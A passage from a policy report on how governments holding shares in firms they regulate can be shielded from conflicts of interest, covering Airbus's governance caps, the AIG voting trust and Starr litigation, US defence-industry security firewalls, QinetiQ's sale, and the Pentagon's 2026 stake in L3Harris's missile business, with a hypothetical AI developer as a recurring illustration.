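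According to the memo, the buyback also needed approval from the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. The Dutch minister had a financial interest in that approval but no authority over the people who would give it. The minister has more influence over the Dutch central bank and the Dutch market regulator, though the Ministerie van Financiën describes both as independent bodies that the minister oversees at a distance.

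### The states that own Airbus

France, Germany and Spain hold their Airbus shares through state-owned companies. France uses Sogepa, Germany uses GZBV, a subsidiary of the state development bank KfW, and Spain uses SEPI. None of these companies is especially independent of its own government. The rules that matter instead limit the three states' influence over Airbus.

Before 2013, these states and two private firms, Daimler and Lagardère, controlled just over half the votes in Airbus's parent company, then called EADS. In 2012 EADS tried to merge with the British arms maker BAE Systems. The talks failed, reportedly because Germany feared losing influence, while Britain worried that states would have too much influence in the merged group (The Local, *Berlin and Paris revamp strategic EADS holdings*, 2012). That December the owners agreed to give up their joint control, and shareholders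 voted on the new rules in March 2013.

The agreement capped the states' holdings at about 12 percent each for France and Germany and 4 percent for Spain. Together they had to stay below 30 percent of the votes, the level at which Dutch law would have forced them to bid for the whole company. They had to deposit any shares above the cap, and could not vote them, until they sold them (Airbus, 2012). Other shareholders may not hold more than 15 percent. If one does and refuses to sell, a Dutch foundation takes the excess shares and gives the shareholder receipts that carry economic rights but no votes.

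The states also lost their special rights over the board. Under the rules in EADS's *Documentation for the Extraordinary General Meeting* (2013), the board proposes its own candidates, no shareholder has a special right to nominate directors, and no serving civil servant may be a director. At least nine of the twelve directors must be independent. The company counts directors as independent only if they have no significant ties to any shareholder holding 5 percent or more of the shares, a stricter threshold than the 10 percent in the Dutch governance code.

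France and Germany cannot nominate Airbus directors, but they can still block some candidates. EADS moved sensitive military assets into a French and a German subsidiary, and each state can approve or reject three outside directors of its subsidiary, though it cannot propose them. Two of the three from each subsidiary must also sit on the main board. Four of Airbus's twelve directors therefore need French or German approval, and two of those four sit on the four-member committee that recommends new directors.

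AIN's *EADS cleans its state shareholder act* (2012) predicted that Paris and Berlin would probably keep choosing the chairman and chief executive, perhaps in rotation. For most of the next thirteen years, a French national held one post and a German held the other. That may reflect government influence, or just the board's own rule about balancing nationalities. The pattern ended when the board picked Amparo Moraleda, its Spanish lead independent director, to take over as chair on 1 October 2026, as Airbus' *All resolutions approved by shareholders at 2026 AGM* (2026) announced.

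The caps have held. At the end of 2025, France and Germany each owned 11 percent of Airbus and Spain owned 4 percent, and every director except the chief executive counted as independent, according to the company's *Information Notice* (2026).

### Why the rules at Airbus have lasted

The most important difference from RBS is probably that Airbus has three state owners who do not fully trust each other. If France tried to place an ally at the top or save a French factory, Germany would expect German workers to lose out. The 2012 agreement uses this rivalry by letting any one of the three states require the others to vote against changes to some of the new rules. In Britain, nobody with comparable power had a reason to stop the chancellor from pressuring RBS.

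The rules are also much harder to change than a framework document because they are in the company's articles of association. Amending the articles takes two-thirds of the votes at a shareholders' meeting, or three-quarters for some provisions. Private shareholders now own most of the company and can go to court if the board ignores the articles.

The states gave up control more easily because they had another way to protect what they cared about most. Missiles and other sensitive military work sit in the defence subsidiaries, so a French government does not need to control all of Airbus to guard its nuclear deterrent. France also obtained a side agreement on EADS's large stake in the fighter-jet maker Dassault. EADS promised to consult the French state before voting those shares and to give it the first chance to buy them.

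Unlike RBS, however, Airbus has not needed a rescue since its reform, and it has made good profits in most years, so voters have had less reason to be angry about its executives' pay. When it announced 15,000 job cuts in June 2020, the French government called the number excessive. Nobody knows whether the rules would survive a bailout, when the states would be providing the money and could demand new terms.

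Most oversight of Airbus is also outside any one owner's control. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency certifies its aircraft, and no French or German minister acting alone can dismiss the agency's head. In 2020 Airbus paid €3.6 billion to settle bribery investigations by French, British and American authorities. France received about €2.1 billion of that and bore about €0.4 billion as a shareholder, so it stood to gain from a large penalty, as Britain did at NatWest. But France would have found it difficult to drop the case quietly, because prosecutors in Britain and the United States, which owned no Airbus shares, were also working on it.

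### One minister above both offices

A holding body can remove a minister's control over the state's votes only if the minister cannot tell it how to vote. The minister cannot instruct NLFI on routine matters, but can do so on the decisions that politicians care about. A holding body can do more to limit a minister's influence over the timing of sales, because a bank selling shares under a trading plan has no reason to wait for a favourable ruling. Even so, the minister usually decides when selling starts.

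A holding body leaves the state's financial interest in place, since the dividends and proceeds still go to the treasury, and may even strengthen it. An ordinary ministry may have nobody whose job is to watch the share price. UKFI employed professionals to protect and create value, and they reported to the chancellor. That is good management of public money, but it also gives the investment a permanent advocate close to the minister.

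A minister who appoints the heads of both a holding body and an oversight body can convey the state's interest as an owner from one to the other, even if everyone obeys strict rules against contact between the two offices. Suppose the holding body owns 10 percent of an AI developer and the oversight body tests the developer's models. The holding body learns from the developer that a safety order may be coming and warns the minister, as its mandate requires, that the state could lose $2 billion. The minister then asks the head of the oversight body, who will rule on the order and whose term is about to expire, whether it really has to come before the summer.

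More distance between the holding body and the firm would not have prevented this, because the influence ran through the minister, so the remedy has to protect the regulator. ABN AMRO's main supervisor is the ECB, and Airbus's aircraft regulator belongs to the EU, so no single owner controls either regulator. A country without a supranational regulator could let the legislature appoint its own for a fixed term that the minister cannot renew or cut short. Edwards and Waverman's telephone study suggests that such formal protections help most where the state owns shares. The law could also require the minister to publish every instruction to the regulator or the holding body, and forbid the holding body from passing on what it learns about a pending ruling.

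## Blind trusts and voting trusts

Trustees hold property in their own names but must manage it for someone else, the beneficiary. Politicians with investments often promise to put them in a blind trust, whose beneficiary neither directs the trustees nor knows what they hold. A government that owns shares in a firm it regulates can usually have only a voting trust, because it would still know that it owned, for example, a tenth of Intel. In a voting trust, trustees hold and vote the shares while the beneficiary keeps the economic rights.

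### An official's own shares

Suppose a federal inspector owns $100,000 of shares in the AI developer from the earlier example. A safety order that cuts the developer's value by 4 percent would cost the inspector $4,000. Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for the inspector to work on that order, because it bars officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in matters in which they know they have a financial interest. The interests of a spouse, minor child, business partner or prospective employer also count.

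The inspector can hand the case to a colleague, or can sell or give up the shares, as a director of the US government's AI-testing body did. The official who appointed the inspector can also grant a waiver by deciding beforehand, in writing, that the interest is too small to affect the work.

An inspector can also avoid a conflict of interest by putting shares in a blind trust. An independent trustee gradually sells them and buys others without telling the inspector what the new ones are. Because section 208 covers only interests that officials know about, the inspector can then rule on any firm. But the inspector knows which assets went into the trust, so federal ethics law treats each one as the inspector's own until the trustee reports that it has been sold or is worth less than $1,000.

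### The government's own shares

Section 208 lists whose financial interests count, and the United States is not on the list. The law does cover any organisation that an official serves as an employee, which might seem to include the government, but the Office of Government Ethics' *18 U.S.C. § 208* (1994) describes the law as covering officials' own interests and those of people with whom they have ties "outside the Government". Counting the government's own interests would also be unworkable, because no tax inspector could audit a company when every audit affects the government's finances.

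The inspector must therefore step aside if they would personally lose $4,000, but not if the government would lose $2 billion. A superior's wish to see the state's investment succeed matters more, but section 208 does not address that either. Federal law also exempts the president and vice president from section 208, so it does not cover the president's personal shareholdings.

The law might apply if the government put one of its officials on the firm's board. As a director, the official would probably need a waiver to work on government decisions about the firm. The board seat would create this restriction, however many shares the government owned.

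### Why a famous asset can't be hidden

A trust that held only the Commerce Department's Intel shares would not be blind, because everyone in the department would still know that the government gained when Intel's price rose. The trust would be blind only if the trustees were free to sell the shares and secretly buy something else. That could suit a government that only wanted a return, but it would defeat the purpose of one that bought the shares to keep chip factories in America. Secrecy would also be difficult, because US securities law generally requires anyone with more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares to disclose the holding.

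A trust that holds a single strategic stake can take over the votes, and perhaps the decision to sell, but the beneficiary still knows what it owns. The Pentagon accepts voting trusts as a way to keep foreign owners from controlling American defence contractors, where the votes are the main concern. When a state owns the shares, its financial interest matters at least as much. The best test of such a trust is the AIG Credit Facility Trust, which held most of the insurer American International Group (AIG) and was openly named after it.

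### Why the New York Fed created the AIG trust

On Friday 12 September 2008, AIG told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that it needed $13 billion to $18 billion. By Monday it needed more than $75 billion. On Tuesday the Federal Reserve approved an $85 billion loan in return for a 79.9 percent government stake in the company, according to *Starr International Company v. US* (Prost and Wallach, 2017), a later appeal court ruling. Officials kept the stake just below 80 percent because at 80 percent the New York Fed would probably have had to put AIG's assets and debts on its own books. The stake fell to 77.9 percent after the Treasury received warrants for another 2 percent.

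Lawyers at the New York Fed and the Treasury doubted that either institution could legally hold the shares. Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, came up with the idea of a trust within days, according to the Court of Federal Claims in *Starr International Company, Inc v. USA* (2015).

Officials also worried about conflicts of interest. Scott Alvarez, general counsel of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, testified that a lender's interests can differ from an owner's. The Federal Reserve held confidential information about many financial firms, and he feared people would think it was using that information to help AIG. The New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Agreement* (2009) lists avoiding conflicts with the bank's "supervisory and monetary policy functions" as a reason for leaving the votes to trustees.

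The legal reason for the trust had weakened by the time the trustees signed the agreement on 16 January 2009. Congress had passed the TARP law in October 2008, and Yale New Bagehot's *The Rescue of American International Group Module F* notes that the law gave the Treasury a basis for holding the shares itself. Avoiding conflicts was by then a stronger reason than it had been in September.

But the trust separated AIG from at most one of the agencies with a conflict of interest. AIG's federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, was part of the Treasury, and the agreement made the Treasury the trust's only beneficiary. Nothing in the agreement restricted contact between the Treasury officials who would benefit from a higher share price and those who supervised the company.

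### Three trustees and their powers

The New York Fed chose the trustees in consultation with the Treasury and set each trustee's pay at $100,000 a year. Jill Considine had run the company that settles most American share trades and had sat on the New York Fed's board until 2004. Chester Feldberg had worked at the New York Fed for 36 years before becoming chairman of Barclays' American business. Douglas Foshee ran El Paso, a natural gas company, and chaired the Houston branch of the Dallas Fed while he was a trustee. By February 2010 Peter Langerman, a fund manager, had replaced Foshee, according to the New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Frequently Asked Questions*.

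The agreement gave them "absolute discretion and control" over the shares, but only subject to its other terms:

| Matter | What the trustees could do | What the Federal Reserve kept |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Vote as they judged best on most matters | The agreement fixed their votes on four changes to AIG's charter and share terms |
| AIG's directors | Elect and remove them | A ban on anyone who had been a director, officer or senior employee of the New York Fed or Treasury in the past year |
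| Sale | Write the plan for selling | The New York Fed had to approve any sale, after consulting the Treasury |
| Trustees' posts | Resign, or jointly remove a colleague | The New York Fed could remove a trustee it reasonably found untrustworthy or derelict |
| Information | Ask what the New York Fed knew as AIG's lender | Minutes, regular reports and copies of whatever AIG sent the trustees |
| Lawsuits | Refuse a settlement that made them personally liable | The New York Fed controlled the defence |
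| End of the trust | – | The Board of Governors could revoke it |

The independence test for trustees was weak. A trustee could not work for the New York Fed, the Treasury or AIG, or have a close relative who did, but could draw a Federal Reserve pension. AIG's new directors had to have been out of the New York Fed and the Treasury for a year, but the trustees who elected them had no waiting period.

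The trustees were legally protected if they acted in good faith "in or not opposed to the best interests of the Treasury". The goal of any sale was to maximise value. The New York Fed added its view that repaying the government and avoiding disruption to financial markets were both consistent with that goal. In October 2008 the future trustees wrote to Baxter that these aims might conflict. The final agreement kept them but called them non-binding.

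### What the trustees did with nearly 80 percent of the votes

The trust received its shares on 4 March 2009, in return for $500,000 and the loan. On 13 May the trustees appeared before a U.S. House committee, where Foshee said AIG needed "a fresh start" and that the trustees had recommended five new directors. By the 2010 annual meeting, the trust had nominated 11 of AIG's 13 directors. After a public outcry over bonuses, the trustees also asked AIG's chief executive, Edward Liddy, to review pay across the company.

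The trustees left the daily running of AIG alone, as the agreement required, and did not attend board meetings. Liddy told Congress that Federal Reserve officials attended nearly all of them. The Court of Federal Claims found that the trustees also consulted the New York Fed before voting and choosing directors. The Fed, as lender, therefore often knew more about AIG than the trustees, who held the shares, and could advise them on how to vote.

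Accounts differ on whether the AIG trust voted on the reverse split that the company's shareholders approved in June 2009. The split turned every 20 shares into one. It cut the number of issued shares from about 3 billion to 150 million but left the permitted total at 5 billion, which made room for the trust to convert its preferred shares into common stock. Yale New Bagehot reports that the trust voted on the split, while the Court of Federal Claims found that the trustees took no part in it.

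### Congress and its auditors

Members of the House committee had two nearly opposite complaints. Representative Jackie Speier said the public owned 79 percent of AIG but had "no say", while other members doubted the trustees' independence because they reported so much to the New York Fed. The trustees replied that they consulted the New York Fed but did not answer to it. J.W. Verret, a law professor, objected that the agreement gave the trustees too much protection from lawsuits.

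In *Statement of the Trustees of the AIG Credit Facility Trust* (Considine, Feldberg and Foshee, 2009), the trustees wrote that the question motivating everything they did was whether the taxpayers' investment in AIG was adequately protected. They interpreted their duty faithfully, but their statement also shows that they were working for the state's interest as an owner.

In June 2010, TARP's Congressional Oversight Panel concluded that the government had used the AIG trust both to avoid conflicts of interest and to avoid breaking the Government Corporation Control Act, which stops agencies from acquiring companies without permission from Congress. The panel also said that taxpayers wanted a good return as AIG shareholders and a stable financial system as citizens. One panel member, Mark McWatters, warned that a trust might delay the sale and make bailouts look more acceptable.

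In testimony in December 2009, GAO compared the government's methods of managing its rescue stakes. Holding shares directly gave the Treasury the most control but exposed it to outside pressure, while a trust could reduce conflicts of interest but left the Treasury with less control. In its reports that year, GAO focused more on whether AIG could repay its debts, which was still unclear.

### How the government sold AIG

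AIG repaid the last of the New York Fed's loan on 14 January 2011. That day the trust converted its holding into 562,868,096 common shares, gave them to the Treasury and dissolved. With the shares it already had, the Treasury now owned about 92 percent of AIG.

The trustees had worked on a plan for selling the AIG shares but never sold any. The Treasury sold all of its AIG stock in six public offerings between May 2011 and December 2012, the first at $29 a share and the last at $32.50. It received at least $17.6 billion for the shares that had been in the trust. This was a good result for taxpayers, but because the Treasury chose the dates, it is little evidence of whether trustees can separate the timing of a sale from the government's other decisions.

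A voting trust does not stop a government from making tax rules that raise the value of its own shares. A company that changes owners normally loses much of its right to set old losses against future taxes. Between 2008 and 2010 the Treasury issued notices that exempted the firms it had rescued, including AIG, from this rule. The exemption made their shares more valuable just as the Treasury was preparing to sell them, and in 2012 former members of the Oversight Panel called for an end to AIG's tax break. The Treasury had a reasonable defence, because Congress wrote the rule to stop companies from buying others for their tax losses, which is not the purpose of a rescue. But the Treasury still stood to gain as a shareholder from an exemption it had written, and the trustees' control of the votes did not change that.

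### The Starr lawsuits

Starr International, a large AIG shareholder controlled by former AIG chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued the government in 2011, seeking more than $20 billion for itself and other shareholders. After a 37-day trial, Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims ruled in June 2015 that the Federal Reserve had no power to demand shares in return for an emergency loan. He awarded no money, because without the loan the shares would have been worth nothing.

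Wheeler also rejected the argument that the trust made the deal lawful, calling it "a classic elevation of form over substance". He cited the trustees' long ties to the Federal Reserve and the New York Fed's power to appoint and remove them. The government had also picked AIG's chief executive, and the New York Fed had hundreds of advisers working on the company.

Judge Paul Engelmayer had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2012, when he dismissed Starr's separate suit against the New York Fed. He found that the New York Fed did not control AIG, relying partly on the discretion the agreement gave the trustees. Engelmayer ruled before any trial, whereas Wheeler heard weeks of testimony about what officials actually did, which probably explains much of the difference. The New York Fed's *FRBNY Amicus Brief in Federal Circuit* (2015) disputed Wheeler's findings and argued that the trustees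 had acted independently.

No higher court resolved the dispute over the trust. In May 2017 the federal appeals court held that any claim over the shares belonged to AIG, so its shareholders could not bring it. The court set aside Wheeler's ruling that the deal was illegal, without endorsing his other disputed findings. In a separate opinion, Judge Evan Wallach would have held that the law allowed the Federal Reserve to take shares. The Supreme Court declined to hear Starr's appeal on 26 March 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*.

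Richard Paisner is suing over the Intel stake on Intel's behalf, which avoids the problem that defeated Starr. Starr had also brought claims on AIG's behalf, but the trial court dismissed them in 2013 after AIG's board refused to sue. Under Delaware law, as Prost and Wallach explain, a shareholder can sue for the company without the board only if the board wrongly refused or its members cannot judge the matter impartially. Paisner's accusations against Intel's directors may help him argue that they cannot be impartial.

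### The Warner and Corker bill

The AIG agreement set no sale date. The trustees were to aim to sell within a "reasonably practicable time" after AIG had repaid its loan and redeemed the Treasury's TARP preferred shares. The only firm limit was a standard trust-law clause that would have ended the trust 21 years after the death of the last of the trustees' descendants who were alive when it was created. That could have been a century away.

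In June 2009 Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Bob Corker, a Republican, proposed a trust with a deadline. Their bill would cover companies in which the government had acquired a stake of more than 20 percent through TARP, including AIG, Citigroup and General Motors (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2009). The president would appoint three trustees. The Treasury could not spend more TARP money until it had transferred all its shares in these companies, voting and non-voting, to the trust.

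Corker and Warner introduced a second version of the bill later that year. It would have required the trustees to sell everything by 24 December 2011, according to LegiList's summary, *TARP Recipient Ownership Trust Act of 2009* (2009). The trustees could have asked for more time only by reporting to Congress that a sale would not maximise the company's profitability and the taxpayers' return. Under a companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *TARP Recipient Ownership Trust Act of 2009* (2009), Congress would then have had to approve the trust's continuation by a joint resolution, using a fast procedure set out in the bill.

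The deadline could have been expensive. At the end of 2011 AIG's shares traded at about $23, and the Treasury still held roughly 1.455 billion of them. It sold them all the following year for $29 or more, so a sale at the deadline would have brought in at least:

1.455 billion × ($29 − $23) = $8.7 billion less

A forced sale of that size would probably have pushed the price down further. The trustees would have had a strong case for an extension, but one based entirely on the return. A regulator's need to be free of the state's financial interest was not a reason to keep to the date, and the bill gave regulators no part in the decision.

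The Senate bill died in the Banking Committee (LegiScan, *TARP Recipient Ownership Trust Act of 2009*, 2009). The House version, introduced in September 2009 with 19 cosponsors from both parties, went no further. Its threshold would exclude most of today's American holdings. Even a threshold half as high would exclude the 9.9 percent stake in Intel.

### What trustees would need

The case for a trust depends first on the trustees being independent of the government. People who understand a large insurer or an AI developer have usually worked with its regulators, its competitors or the company itself, so some ties are unavoidable. In the AIG trustees' favour, they had reputations to protect and replaced most of a failed board. A better agreement could still require trustees to have had no ties to the agencies involved for several years, and have someone other than the lender or the beneficiary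 appoint them.

The trustees' duty is harder to get right. Suppose they hold 10 percent of the AI developer, and shareholders propose delaying a risky model, which would cost the company $20 billion. Trustees told to maximise the value of their shares would count a $2 billion loss and probably vote against the delay, even if it would spare the public $25 billion of harm. A duty to put safety first would avoid this, but it would turn three investors into a second regulator without test results or staff. I think it would be better to keep the duty financial and forbid the trustees to lobby the oversight body or vote to resist its orders.

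The government must also be unable to replace trustees who displease it. The New York Fed could dismiss an AIG trustee only for serious reasons, but the Board of Governors could revoke the whole trust. A legislature could protect trustees better by writing their terms into law. A later legislature could repeal that law, though it would have to do so in public.

Even with ideal trustees, the state would keep the $2 billion interest and whatever its officials learn from the firm when the state lends to it or buys from it. Trustees could have more effect on the timing of sales if the law let them sell by a fixed date without anyone's permission. A minister could then no longer delay a sale until after a difficult ruling, but one who knew the date could still press the regulator to delay the ruling until then.

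## Security firewalls in defence companies

A foreign company may buy an American maker of secret weapons and collect its profits, but it must first accept a firewall, meaning rules that keep people, information and instructions from passing freely between the owner and its American subsidiary. A Pentagon agency, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), inspects the subsidiary to check whether people follow the rules. Nobody inspected the AIG trust in this way to check that its trustees kept their distance from the New York Fed.

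The main rules are in section 117.11 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A related rule, eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, applies when a foreign interest has the power to direct a company's affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. That power can be indirect and can come from contracts as well as shares, so a foreign customer that a company depended on heavily might count as an influence even if it owned no shares.

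### From a board resolution to a voting trust

A company that wants to handle secrets must declare its foreign ties, and DCSA then decides which of five agreements it needs. The more control the foreign owner would otherwise have, the more the agreement takes away:

| Agreement | Foreign owner's position | Who sits on the board | What the owner may learn | Who approves contacts with the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
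| Board resolution | Cannot elect a director | The existing directors | What any shareholder learns | No special approval |
| Security control agreement | Has a right to a board seat but no control | The owner's representatives, company officers and at least one outside director | Business information, but no secrets without authorisation | The security officer or an outside director |
| Special security agreement | Controls the company | As above, but outside directors outnumber the owner's representatives | Business information, but no secrets without authorisation | The security officer or an outside director |
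| Proxy agreement | Would control the company | Proxy holders and company officers, with nobody from the owner | Mainly financial reports | The proxy holders |
| Voting trust | Would control the company | Trustees and company officers, with nobody from the owner | Mainly financial reports | The trustees |

DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* illustrates the board resolution with a British investor who holds 10 percent of a company's votes and cannot appoint a director. The board formally acknowledges the holding and certifies every year that the investor has no access to secrets. If the same rules covered the US government's stake in Intel, which is about as large and comes with no board seat, they might require little more than a board resolution.

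Once a foreign owner can put someone on the board, the company must add outside directors. These must be American citizens with security clearances, and DCSA must approve them. *How FOCI Boards Work*, a guide by the consultancy ISI, says they must also be "completely disinterested", with no earlier involvement with the company or its owner. The AIG trustees would have failed a test like that because of their ties to the Federal Reserve.

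A special security agreement lets a foreign owner keep control of the business but can limit which secrets the company handles. Before the company can access Top Secret material, codes or nuclear weapons data, the government must normally decide that access serves the national interest. Since October 2020, Congress has exempted companies with British, Canadian or Australian parents from this requirement. The U.S. Army's *FOCI Mitigation Instruments*, an older guide, notes that a security control agreement carries no such limits on access.

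Every agreement above the board resolution requires a permanent Government Security Committee, made up of the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees and the company's cleared officers. Employees need approval before visiting the parent company. The security officer can usually approve routine business visits, an outside director or proxy holder decides on the rest, and the company keeps a record. Separate plans cover email, telephone calls and shared services such as payroll, because a parent that runs its subsidiary's computers could read the subsidiary's files remotely.

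The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) describes the three lighter agreements as mitigating foreign influence, and proxy agreements and voting trusts as negating it. Under a proxy agreement, the owner gives its voting rights to cleared Americans but keeps legal title to the shares, which it would give up in a voting trust. Under both, the owner keeps its economic rights and a say over a few fundamental matters, such as a sale, merger or bankruptcy of the company. In return, the company can compete for any classified work.

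DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* tells outside directors, proxy holders and trustees to serve the company's best interests in a manner "consistent with the national security concerns of the United States". The AIG trustees had no comparable duty to the public beyond protecting its investment. To enforce the agreements, DCSA meets each security committee every year, reads the committee's compliance report and reviews the company's sites. It can also suspend a clearance the company needs to win classified contracts, so a foreign owner that breaks the firewall risks the value of its investment.

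White & Case's *FOCI Update* notes that DCSA can alter its template agreements to deal with the risks it finds at a particular company.

### Two British companies in America

BAE Systems runs its large American business under a special security agreement. The parent has representatives on the American board, but American outsiders outnumber them. BAE's British executives have said they see the American arm's financial results but not much of its technology. The British government, like the American one, protects secrets within the group, and its special share requires most of the parent's directors to be British.

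QinetiQ accepted a stricter arrangement for QinetiQ North America. Under the proxy agreement, American proxy holders cast QinetiQ's votes and sat on the subsidiary's board. QinetiQ had no representative of its own on the board and no direct control over operations. It received financial reports and held approved meetings with the proxy holders.

QinetiQ could not make the daily decisions of its American services business, but it still bore the losses. In 2013 it wrote the business down by more than £250 million as US defence spending fell, and it sold the business the next year. Foreign owners accept this arrangement because the alternative is usually to stay out of the world's largest defence market, and because they keep the right to sell.

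### Three audits in twenty-one years

GAO has repeatedly found weaknesses in how the Pentagon enforces these rules. In July 2005, GAO's *Industrial Security* examined the Defense Security Service (now DCSA), which oversaw more than 11,000 cleared facilities. The service relied on foreign-owned contractors to report their own foreign deals, and some took several months to do so. One foreign-owned contractor appeared to have had access to classified information for at least six months before any protective measure was in place.

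The agency could not say how many contractors were operating under protective agreements or how well they complied overall. Its field staff told the auditors that they lacked the training and research tools to understand complicated corporate structures. In a later update on its 2005 recommendations, GAO reported that the agency was drawing up a strategy to track pending cases but still had no plan to collect the dates of foreign deals and of the measures that followed. Both dates were needed to calculate how long secrets had been exposed.

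In May 2018, GAO's *Protecting Classified Information* credited the agency with better methods for identifying contractors under possible foreign influence and a simpler process for granting clearances. But the agency lacked the staff to visit every cleared facility, and it left about 60 percent of them unreviewed in 2016.

DCSA now covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the US government's classified contracts. For an audit published in April 2026, GAO held focus groups with 80 of the agency's regional staff and made four recommendations, all of which the Pentagon accepted. They included giving those staff better analytical tools and consulting users more about a new computer system, which GAO warned might otherwise have the same problems as the old one. GAO no longer questioned whether the agency knew which firms it was supervising, which is progress, but inspectors still lacked some of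 the tools they needed 21 years after the first audit.

The Pentagon is extending ownership checks beyond classified work. Holland & Knight (2025) describe an instruction that requires officials to examine who really owns a contractor before awarding it a contract or research grant. A proposed purchasing rule, *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (Federal Register, 2026), followed in May 2026 and drew 36 comments before the comment period closed in July.

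Any firewall around a state's shares would also have the problem of relying on self-reporting. Departments announce their investments, but the contacts that matter, such as a telephone call about an unpublished investigation, leave no trace unless someone involved records them.

### QinetiQ as adviser and bidder

QinetiQ's British business needed a different kind of firewall. Its scientists had long advised the Ministry of Defence on which equipment to buy. In July 2001 the ministry turned about three-quarters of its research agency into a commercial company, QinetiQ, and kept the most sensitive work in a government laboratory. QinetiQ's scientists could then also work for the manufacturers that wanted to sell the ministry equipment.

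The ministry wanted to keep receiving QinetiQ's advice, so it required the company to separate that work from its bids. Before joining a bid, QinetiQ had to check whether its staff were already advising the ministry on the same purchase. If they were, it needed the ministry's agreement and had to assign the advice and the bid to separate teams that could not share files. A committee of QinetiQ's board monitored the system, and the ministry could use its special share to require the company to maintain it.

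The ministry had strong reason to look for breaches of QinetiQ's firewall, because it would end up with the wrong equipment if QinetiQ's advice favoured a manufacturer that was paying the company. It also had other experts in its own laboratory. Outsiders had less information, because neither the advice nor most of the arrangements for separating teams were public.

The ministry did not build a comparable barrier between its roles as QinetiQ's owner and its largest customer. In early 2003 it sold about a third of the company to Carlyle, an American private equity firm, for £42 million. Around the same time it gave QinetiQ a 25-year contract, worth up to £5.6 billion, to run its test ranges. The price the ministry agreed to pay under that contract also affected what it could get for its shares.

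A ministry selling its shares benefits if investors expect generous contracts, but the public pays for those contracts later. Once Carlyle owned about 34 percent of QinetiQ, the same share of any extra profit belonged to Carlyle. The ministry therefore had good reason to settle the test-range contract before it chose a buyer. In November 2007, the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reported that the ministry had picked Carlyle as its preferred bidder while important terms, including those of that contract, were still open. Carlyle then lowered its offer, and there was no rival bidder left to push it back up.

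The auditors concluded that taxpayers could have received tens of millions of pounds more. They also criticised the rewards for QinetiQ's managers, who had discussed their own incentives with bidders during the sale. The ten most senior managers had invested about £540,000 in shares that were worth about £107 million, roughly 200 times as much, when QinetiQ joined the stock market in February 2006.

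The ministry deserves credit for turning a government agency into a viable company and for keeping most of the shares until the listing, which let taxpayers share in the rise in value. It sold its last 19 percent in September 2008 for about £250 million. QinetiQ's firewall controlled what the company's advisers told its bidding teams. It was never meant to protect taxpayers from a badly designed sale, and the costly mistakes came from the order in which the ministry made its decisions.

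### The Pentagon's $1 billion in rocket motors

In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would invest $1 billion in the missile business of L3Harris, an American defence contractor. L3Harris and Northrop Grumman are the only domestic suppliers of large solid rocket motors, which propel many of the missiles the Pentagon buys. Critics objected that the department would choose between bids from a company it partly owned and bids from companies in which it had no stake.

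The parties signed on 16 April and closed the deal later that month. L3Harris' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) sets out the main terms:

| Part of the deal | Terms |
|---|---|
| Investment | $1 billion for convertible preferred shares and warrants in the subsidiary Aerojet Rocketdyne Holdings |
| At a stock-market listing | The preferred shares convert automatically into common shares at 80 percent of the listing price |
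| Warrants | A right to buy 3 percent of the listed company at an average of 110 percent of the listing price |
| Expected stake | Less than 10 percent, including the warrants |
| Early exit | The company may buy back the preferred shares and warrants under certain conditions |

If the preferred shares account for the full $1 billion, the discount would give the Pentagon common shares worth:

$1 billion ÷ 0.80 = $1.25 billion

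The Pentagon would make $250 million on paper on the first day, whatever the listing price. The warrants would account for 3 percent of the company, so these shares would have to make up less than about 7 percent for the whole stake to stay below 10 percent. L3Harris therefore seems to have expected the company to be worth at least about $18 billion.

These terms could tempt the Pentagon to hold back good news until after the listing, whereas an owner about to sell usually wants it out early. Suppose the Pentagon is about to place an order that would raise the company's value by 20 percent. If it announces the order before the listing, the listing price will reflect the news and the Pentagon will get $1.25 billion of shares. If it waits until just after the listing, those shares will rise to $1.5 billion, and at a listing value of $18 billion the warrants will be worth exercising for another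 $54 million. The Pentagon would make this gain at the expense of investors who sold or priced the shares without knowing about the order.

The Pentagon does not appear to have done this. In July 2026, when a listing still seemed close, it announced two agreements with L3Harris to expand production of motors for the PAC-3 and THAAD missile interceptors over seven years. It probably cared far more about getting interceptors than about the return on its $1 billion investment. But investors in a future listing cannot know which orders the department is planning, and the department will decide when to announce them.

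L3Harris has postponed the listing until at least mid-2027. It filed confidential papers for the listing on 29 April, and Bloomberg Law's *L3Harris Missile Arm Axyv Picks JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley for IPO* (2026) reported in June that the business, by then named Axyv, could raise up to $2 billion as soon as July. L3Harris's chief executive, Chris Kubasik, said that market conditions "do not reflect the value we're building", according to Breaking Defense's *L3Harris postpones missile unit IPO until mid-2027* (2026). Robert Stallard, an analyst at Vertical Research Partners, suggested another reason, that investors might be wary of going first into an untried arrangement.

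Kubasik left in August after a code of conduct investigation (Wilkers, 2026, *Defense firm L3Harris promotes Mehta to CEO in abrupt leadership change*). The new chief executive, Sam Mehta, told investors on 29 October that L3Harris had booked $11 billion of PAC-3 and THAAD orders. The company planned to triple its deliveries of THAAD motors in 2027 and double those for PAC-3 (Coleman, 2026, *L3harris Tops $11 Billion in PAC-3 and THAAD Orders*).

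In December 2026 the Pentagon still holds preferred shares and warrants in L3Harris's Missile Solutions business, which has no public share price. L3Harris will keep a majority stake and control even after a listing, according to Washington Technology's *L3Harris presses pause on Missile Solutions IPO plan* (2026). The preferred shares' conversion depends on a listing date that L3Harris chooses, so the Pentagon will remain an owner for at least as long as L3Harris thinks the market undervalues the business. The Pentagon's own orders are among the main things that determine the business's value.

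### When the government is the owner

Governments could borrow much from the American firewalls. The office that holds the state's shares could log every contact with the firm and its regulator, and ask a security officer before any non-routine contact. Directors with no recent ties to the government could approve what the firm sends to its state shareholder. Inspectors could read the logs once a year and interview the people named in them. None of this would be technically difficult, since hundreds of pages of American templates and training material already exist.
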